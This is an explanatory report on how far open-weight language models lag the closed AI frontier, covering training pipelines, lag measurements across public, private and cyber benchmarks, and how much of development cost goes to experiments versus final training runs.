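# Can open-weight AI developers keep pace with the frontier, and how much does building on public work save them?

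## What are open-weight models, and what does it mean to build on public artifacts?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds to text. Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's own service or interface. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because it covers any downloadable weights, regardless of the licence or what else the developer releases. The developer may keep the training data, code and record of failed experiments private.

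The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put it about three months behind the frontier, meaning the highest capability of any publicly available model at a given date. The companies at the frontier have far more computing power, or compute, than Moonshot. One explanation for the short lag is that open-weight developers build on public artifacts: weights, data, code, technical reports and anything else that one developer publishes and another can use.

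### How a developer makes a model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, built the Olmo 3 models in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of making them, with token counts and running times. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter model this way on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.

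Mid-training continues the same training on a much smaller, more carefully selected set of data. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, with some worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Ai2 then trained the larger model on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents, so it could handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. At this point the developer has a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer requests.

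Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, and Ai2 did it in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers, many of which include long written-out reasoning. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can check a final number or run code against tests.

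A developer can keep adding reinforcement learning long after the base model is finished. Ai2 continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1, scored more than 20 points higher on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro the same way, on a far larger scale. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, in which reinforcement learning covered hundreds of kinds of task at once. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long programming jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

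Before each stage, the developer must choose which data to use and in what proportions, how to arrange the network, and how large each adjustment should be. An ablation is an experiment that changes one of these choices and holds the rest fixed. Running ablations at full size would cost too much, so developers use proxy runs, which are small training runs used to predict which choice will be better at full size. The largest proxy model Ai2 used to guide Olmo 3's pretraining data had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Models this small often do no better than chance on hard mathematics or programming tests, so Ettinger and colleagues had to design measurements that could distinguish good recipes from bad ones at that size. For mid-training, the team tried data sources one at a time and then tested whole mixtures. *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert,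 2025) describes a similar practice at Moonshot, which uses experiments on smaller models to develop the next version of its main one.

Post-training relied more on trial and error. Ai2 ran supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model at four learning rates (the size of each adjustment) in parallel, each for 36 hours on 256 chips. It also needed several reinforcement learning runs to find good settings because, as Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge, the theory there is less developed.

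The final training run, from the first pretraining token to the finished reasoning model, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage took 47 days, and post-training took nine. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost is $2.75 million. This includes the learning-rate sweeps but not the experiments on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer that were used to develop the training recipe.

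### Parameters and mixture-of-experts models

Olmo 3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. The largest open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead. In these models, parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them to process each token, leaving the rest idle.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, but only 55 billion of them, or 5%, are active for any one token. According to TrustList's *Ergo* (2026), the model has 256 experts, of which the router picks 8 for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. DeepSeek-R1 has a similar ratio, with 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active.

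The computation a mixture-of-experts model does for each token depends mainly on its active parameters, so Ergo needs roughly a seventh of the computation per token that Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B needs, although it has more than twice as many parameters. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, Ergo's weights fill 2.22 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed version takes 626 gigabytes. Anyone may download such a model, but running it takes a server with a lot of memory. Total parameter count is also a poor guide to training compute, since a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters can need less compute than a dense model with half as many.

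### Degrees of openness

In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) treats openness as a spectrum. Developers at one end release weights and little else. Fully open models, at the other end, come with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Nvidia's Nemotron models lie in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

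| Degree | What the developer publishes | Examples | What another developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers, through a service or interface | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra | Use the model and study its outputs |
| Open-weight | Weights, often with a technical report | Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 | Run the model, train it further, copy whatever design the report describes |
| Open-weight with partial data | Weights, code, some of the training data | Nemotron | Reuse the published data, though not repeat the training exactly |
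| Fully open | Weights, all training data, code, logs, checkpoints | Olmo 3, Pythia, Marin | Repeat the training, change one ingredient, or restart from any checkpoint |

Most well-known releases are not fully open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the formal definition of open source, asks for information about the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with that definition, and none includes the data recipe. Some releases still include more than weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot also published a technical report, fast code for the attention part of the network, a library for communication between experts on different chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale. The code and report may be worth more to a rival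 laboratory than the weights.

A fully open release lets researchers study how a model was trained. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents Ai2's previous generation of models, which came with thousands of intermediate checkpoints, so researchers could examine the models at many points in training. Open data also lets researchers check whether test questions were in the pretraining data. If a model scores well on a mathematics test after reinforcement learning, the method may have worked, or the model may have already seen the questions in pretraining. An outsider with only the weights has trouble telling which.

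An open-weight model's licence can still rule out some commercial uses. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, and many Qwen models carry Apache 2.0; both let people modify and sell the model with few conditions. Other developers write their own terms. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement above $20 million, and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, requires a security review above $10 billion for its GLM-5.3. Lambert notes that courts have not tested much of this.

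Olmo 3 builds on public artifacts. Its architecture largely follows that of OLMo 2, and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, derives from one that OpenAI published. To decide which tests to group together, Ai2 collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 open-weight models that other groups had trained. The measurements would have been much more expensive if Ai2 had needed to train those models first.

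### Who builds open-weight models

Meta published OPT, with a logbook of its training, in May 2022, and the BigScience collaboration released BLOOM two months later. The present ecosystem began with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. The French startup Mistral released Mistral 7B in September and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral in December, and for a while European models drew most of the downloads. The United States regained the lead with Llama 3 in April 2024.

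On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek gave it the MIT licence, whereas it had restricted the use of R1's predecessor, V3. Brand and Lambert credit that decision with leading many Chinese laboratories to release their own models openly. Alibaba's Qwen 3 appeared in April 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July. In the United States, OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and by autumn 2026 Meta again had an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open.

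Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model then available. Its successor, the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3.1 Pro, followed in October, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Less than a month later, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight language model. Amazon (2026) ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks in its announcement, most of which Amazon ran itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on most of the public benchmarks.

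Chinese models also lead in use, though they took the lead in quality first. In Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best Chinese open-weight model passed the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice Llama's 476 million.

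Download totals are weak evidence of which developers are near the frontier. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the total each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds almost nothing. About three quarters of all downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including Moonshot and OpenAI. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek has the largest share of downloads, at 47%.

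Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, come closer to measuring actual use. The Chinese share of tokens among the leading open models there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

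The count of derivatives, which are models made by training an existing one further, is the most informative of these figures about reuse. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and for 70% in February 2026, nearly all of them Qwen. The count misses much of what open developers take from each other. A laboratory that reads DeepSeek's technical report and trains its own model from scratch on the same design saves itself many experiments, but its model isn't counted as a derivative.

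### Three claims about open development

The case that open-weight developers can keep pace with much richer closed laboratories contains three claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true. For example, sharing could save open developers a lot of money, but they could still fall behind if closed laboratories' budgets grew faster than the savings.

1. Open-weight developers can stay close to the frontier, with a lag of months that does not steadily widen, on much less compute.
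2. Shared work lowers their costs. When one laboratory publishes a design that works, the others can adopt it without paying for the experiments that found it. Economists call this a spillover.
3. A smaller open ecosystem yields more reliable findings, because a few developers who train real models on each other's published results should notice sooner when one of those results is wrong.

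## How far behind are the best open-weight models?

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models about two to ten months behind the frontier. Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests, but how the lag is calculated also matters. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates the calculation.

### Calculating a lag

For each open-weight model, Raschka compares the day its weights became public with the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December, when Raschka did the calculation, it was 93 days.

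The two numbers differ because 29 days have passed since the release. A model's lag at release is fixed, but the current lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, around the end of July. If no other open-weight model had passed it, the current lag would have climbed above six months by early November, just before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 days. A comparison made soon after a strong open release therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are on an average day.

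The starting date is also debatable. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. For someone who only wanted to use the model, the lag would be 52 days.

Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026.

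All of these numbers describe the past. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the same index, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. Nobody can measure how long open-weight developers will take to reach 368 until one of them does.

### Scores that combine many tests

A single benchmark can't track models over several years, because they soon answer nearly all its questions correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for putting models and benchmarks on one scale, even when the models have not all taken the same tests. Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm that compiles the Progress Index, says in *AI Trends* that the index is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams.

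CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version for its own comparisons. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model completes the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model therefore has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and a better chance at easier ones. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI then rescales the results so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success on any task.

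The longest-running measurements of the lag come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average hides large swings. For a few weeks in mid-2024 there was no lag at all, because Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (On Raschka's index, the same Llama model was 71 days behind.)

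Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found that open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since the start of the year. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To allow for noise, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. An open-weight model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

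That rule is lenient and can only shorten the lag, because it counts an open-weight model as matching closed models that are probably better. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The eight-point gap also supports the longer figure, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

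The rise from 3.5 months to four is too small to show that the lag grew between the two studies. A newer estimate suggests the gap has narrowed. Mozilla put it at five ECI points on 1 September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, compared with Epoch's eight, though Mozilla's figure is for a single day and Epoch's is an average over five months.

Mozilla also estimated the lag from task lengths measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's task length is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 this was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trend lines to these data and got a lag of about 4.4 months. In this fit, the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling, and the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open-weight model could at the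 same date. Mozilla describes its fit as a simplified reproduction of METR's method, so it is probably best treated as a rough check on Epoch's estimate of four months.

Index scores can also shift because the tests change. Artificial Analysis publishes a better-known score, the Intelligence Index, and revises its tests every few weeks or months. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026. Its stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, scored only 55 in October, on the ten tests that Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists. That still put it second on launch day, as Willison points out. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the best models from Google and OpenAI tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Anthropic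 had released Fable 5.2 in between, and Artificial Analysis may have changed the tests again, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so the questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. The people who run a private benchmark keep its questions secret.

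In late spring 2026, the best open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind the closed frontier on nine public benchmarks, but about 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. These estimates measure the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold on a benchmark, such as 40%, and the first open-weight model crossing it. They use about 110 such crossings. The method agrees well with Raschka's where the two overlap. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months (130 days) after OpenAI's o1-preview, the same gap that Raschka gets.

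DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same split within a single model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks that CAISI had committed to in advance and found it roughly level with GPT-5, a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek itself wrote in its technical paper that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

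| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

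CAISI's results suggest that tuning to public tests, the obvious explanation, is not the only one. V4 Pro was also far behind on the hacking challenges, which are public. Scores on the science and mathematics tests are close to the maximum, so those tests no longer separate the models. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored 87% and 90% on them. Part of the apparent difference between public and private tests is therefore due to some tests being older and easier than others.

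Zhipu's GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern two months later. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench against 61% for Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI found it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

Private tests may be unfair to open-weight models. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models to avoid sending secret questions to the developer, and a faulty hosting setup can lower a model's score. This may have inflated some of the gaps of 8 to 10 months. It can't account for CAISI's results, because CAISI ran both models on its own servers and first reproduced scores that the developers had reported. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. For example, OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath,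 which would raise closed models' scores and exaggerate the lag.

Kimi K3 shows that open-weight models don't always do worse on hidden questions. AA-Briefcase is a fully private benchmark in which models work through thousands of input files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups. It was new when Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot had little chance to tune for it. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 an Elo rating of 1543, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and well above Claude Opus 4.8 at 1347. On the usual Elo scale, Kimi K3 would win about 46% of direct comparisons with Claude Fable 5. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, scored 816.

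### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the lag is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can run a comparable model without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

Both ends of that 2026 range come from GLM-5.2. AISI tested it on 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell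 whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

Kimi K3 got further but still trailed the most capable US models. In the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for those US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two institutes also tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models exploited an average of 20 of these flaws to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them.

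The closed frontier moved sharply in April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps so far in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month figure did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of March or April. The comparison uses an Epoch index that began with about fifteen cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. By this measure, open-weight models had matched little or none of the April jump half a year later.

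A developer can also widen the cyber lag on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. A low cyber score for K3.1 Pro would therefore be poor evidence about its general ability.

### Daily work

People who use both open-weight and closed models often report a wider gap than benchmark scores suggest. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis gave Kimi K3 a higher composite score than Claude Fable 5 on tests of coding, research and office work, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work. They attributed this partly to the better products Anthropic has built around the model and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

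Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American closed laboratories do, but calls it naive to attribute their results to that alone. Lambert finds the open models less robust in use. Users have to restart long agent sessions more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex, and the models handle very long inputs less well. In a long-input test that Mozilla cites, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

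The gap also depends on the kind of work. In Mozilla's summary of Kimi K3's results, most of which Moonshot ran itself, the model came first in a public vote on website design and scored 88.3 on tasks in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5. That is three times its deficit on AA-Briefcase, which covers similar work, so it would be hard to defend a general claim about knowledge work from either test.

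Scores also don't show how long a model takes or how much it costs to run. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Other open-weight models cost less. AISI estimates that a long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' own prices. A user with a fixed budget may get more value from a model that is behind the frontier but costs a small fraction as much, and measuring the lag in months does not capture that.

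### Models the public cannot use

All the lags given so far are measured against closed models that the public could use. Closed laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, or have released only to selected customers. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mid-2026, it also tested Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, almost twice GLM-5.2's score. On a test of writing software exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

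The measured lag can depend heavily on which dates are compared. Ergo matches Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Anthropic released Fable 5 175 days before Amazon released Ergo. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that Fable 5's underlying model may have finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before its release. Counting from then until Ergo's release gives a lag of 289 days. That overstates the lag, because Amazon must also have spent some time testing Ergo before releasing it, and nobody outside the company knows how long.

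Such delays go back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. So the published figures have probably always understated the gap between what open-weight developers can build and what the leading laboratories already have. It is harder to say whether they understate it more than they used to, because that depends on how long laboratories now hold models back.

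### Where the measures agree

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months even on a test with little connection to code or mathematics, which asked about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November to December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
| ECI, lenient rule for a match | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
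| ECI, strict rule for a match | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Task lengths | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Late spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Late spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
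| Furniture photographs | September 2026 | 7 months |

All of these estimates put the best open-weight models behind the frontier by less than a year. The lags are shortest on broad indexes that include many public tests and longest on hidden or unfamiliar tests.

Timing accounts for some of the rest. The lags of eight months or more all date from before Kimi K3, which did unusually well on AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark. The lag on private tests may have shrunk since then. But Kimi K3 was far behind on exploits, so it may simply have been good at the kind of office work in AA-Briefcase. Running K3.1 Pro on CAISI's full set of tests would help settle this. For now, three months is a fair estimate of the lag on broad benchmarks at the end of 2026, and six months or more is a safer estimate for difficult work that the developer could not prepare for.

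### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models caught up twice as fast in each era as in the one before. They divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measured how long open-weight models took to match each era's first important closed model.

The first era, early scaling, began with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a composite of four tests, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it 8.5 months later. The third era, in which models work as agents, began in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed 4.8 months later.

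This result shows how quickly a breakthrough spreads, but it doesn't show that the current lag has halved, because closed labs keep releasing models while open developers catch up with the first one. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. The catch-up time also depends on how far ahead the first model was, and that gap was 12.1 points at the start of the reasoning era, compared with 35.8 in the era before.

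The halving also depends on which models are compared. Cloutier and colleagues did not count the original DeepSeek-R1 as a match for o1-preview because it fell 12.1 points short on their tests. On Raschka's index, it matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. If that figure were used for the middle era, the catch-up time would fall steeply once and then stop falling. The choice of models also matters in the third era, because GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the SemiAnalysis tests and open-weight models needed six months to pass GPT-5.2.

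Other evidence on the trend is mixed. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. But on the 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both the public and the private tests. Epoch's averages barely changed.

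In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) showed how easily one index can mislead. The lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe this projection. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from the same firm, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. On the projected crossover date, Raschka measured K3.1 Pro's lag at 93 days.

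## How much of the cost of a model is experiments rather than the final training run?

Sharing research can save open-weight developers a lot of money only if experiments make up much of the cost of a model. At OpenAI, Zhipu, MiniMax and Ai2, the final training runs of released models took between about a tenth and a quarter of development compute, which is all the compute a developer uses to make models. The rest was exploratory compute, which covers ablations, failed runs, synthetic data and models that were never released.

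### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The most widely quoted training cost of any open-weight model, $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, covers only the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases this figure on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

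Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours, training on long documents took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. The last number is so small partly because DeepSeek generated some of V3's training data with a separate reasoning model, and the total excludes the cost of making that model.

Lambert, then on Ai2's Olmo team, guesses in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the pretraining experiments for V3 used two to four times the compute of the reported run. At the same price per unit of compute, they would have cost another $11 million to $22 million. He bases the guess on the common practice of doing thousands of proxy runs, not on records from DeepSeek.

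SemiAnalysis compares the $6 million headline figure to quoting the cost of one part as the price of a whole product, and estimates that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. The hardware total isn't the cost of V3 either, since DeepSeek could use the same chips for other models before and after it.

The right figure depends on who is paying. DeepSeek had to work out how to train the model, so it paid for the experiments too. Lambert argues that if DeepSeek had released V3 with all its data and code, the $5.6 million could be taken at face value, because another developer could then repeat the final run without the research. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed report but not the data, so another developer would have to pay more than $5.6 million but less than DeepSeek's total cost.

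### Estimates from company accounts

Few companies publish how they divide their compute. The first estimate for a frontier laboratory came from Epoch AI, which used press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI's 2024 accounts listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Assuming three years would make the total $6 billion.

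Epoch then estimated that the final runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost roughly $500 million. Most of that was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, so the estimated share of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs depends heavily on one model, whose cluster size Epoch estimated partly from satellite images.

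Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), then provided better data. They listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on compute for research and development. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Zhipu spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these amounts with the estimated cost of each company's final runs.

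The filings don't give the cost of individual training runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the number of operations each model needed:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chip-hours a training run needs equal its total operations divided by the product of peak speed, utilization and 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for an H800. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the run achieves. On H800s, a run of 10²⁴ operations at 25% utilization takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

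Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3. They assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning, because writing answers keeps a chip less busy than training on them. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. Each repetition used the same price and utilization assumptions for every model, so an error in either would shift all the costs in the same direction rather than average out. To allow for the delay between spending and release, they matched each company's spending to models that came out about a quarter later.

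The final-run shares were 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Zhipu and 22.6% for MiniMax. The differences between the companies are less certain than the general pattern. MiniMax did not disclose enough about its video model Hailuo 02 to estimate its training cost precisely. Denain and Wu put it at $18 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This share is too low because MiniMax's total spending still includes the Hailuo experiments.

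Zhipu's 12.3% is probably a little high. Its disclosed figure covers only compute services bought from other companies, not hardware that Zhipu owns, so total development compute cost more than $216 million.

All three shares measure money spent rather than operations performed. Chips often sit idle during research while people debug a failed job or wait for the next one, whereas a final run keeps them busy. If chip utilization during experiments were half that of final runs, final runs that took 10% of a company's spending would account for about 18% of its operations. Money is the better measure of how much a follower can save, because the developer pays for idle chips too.

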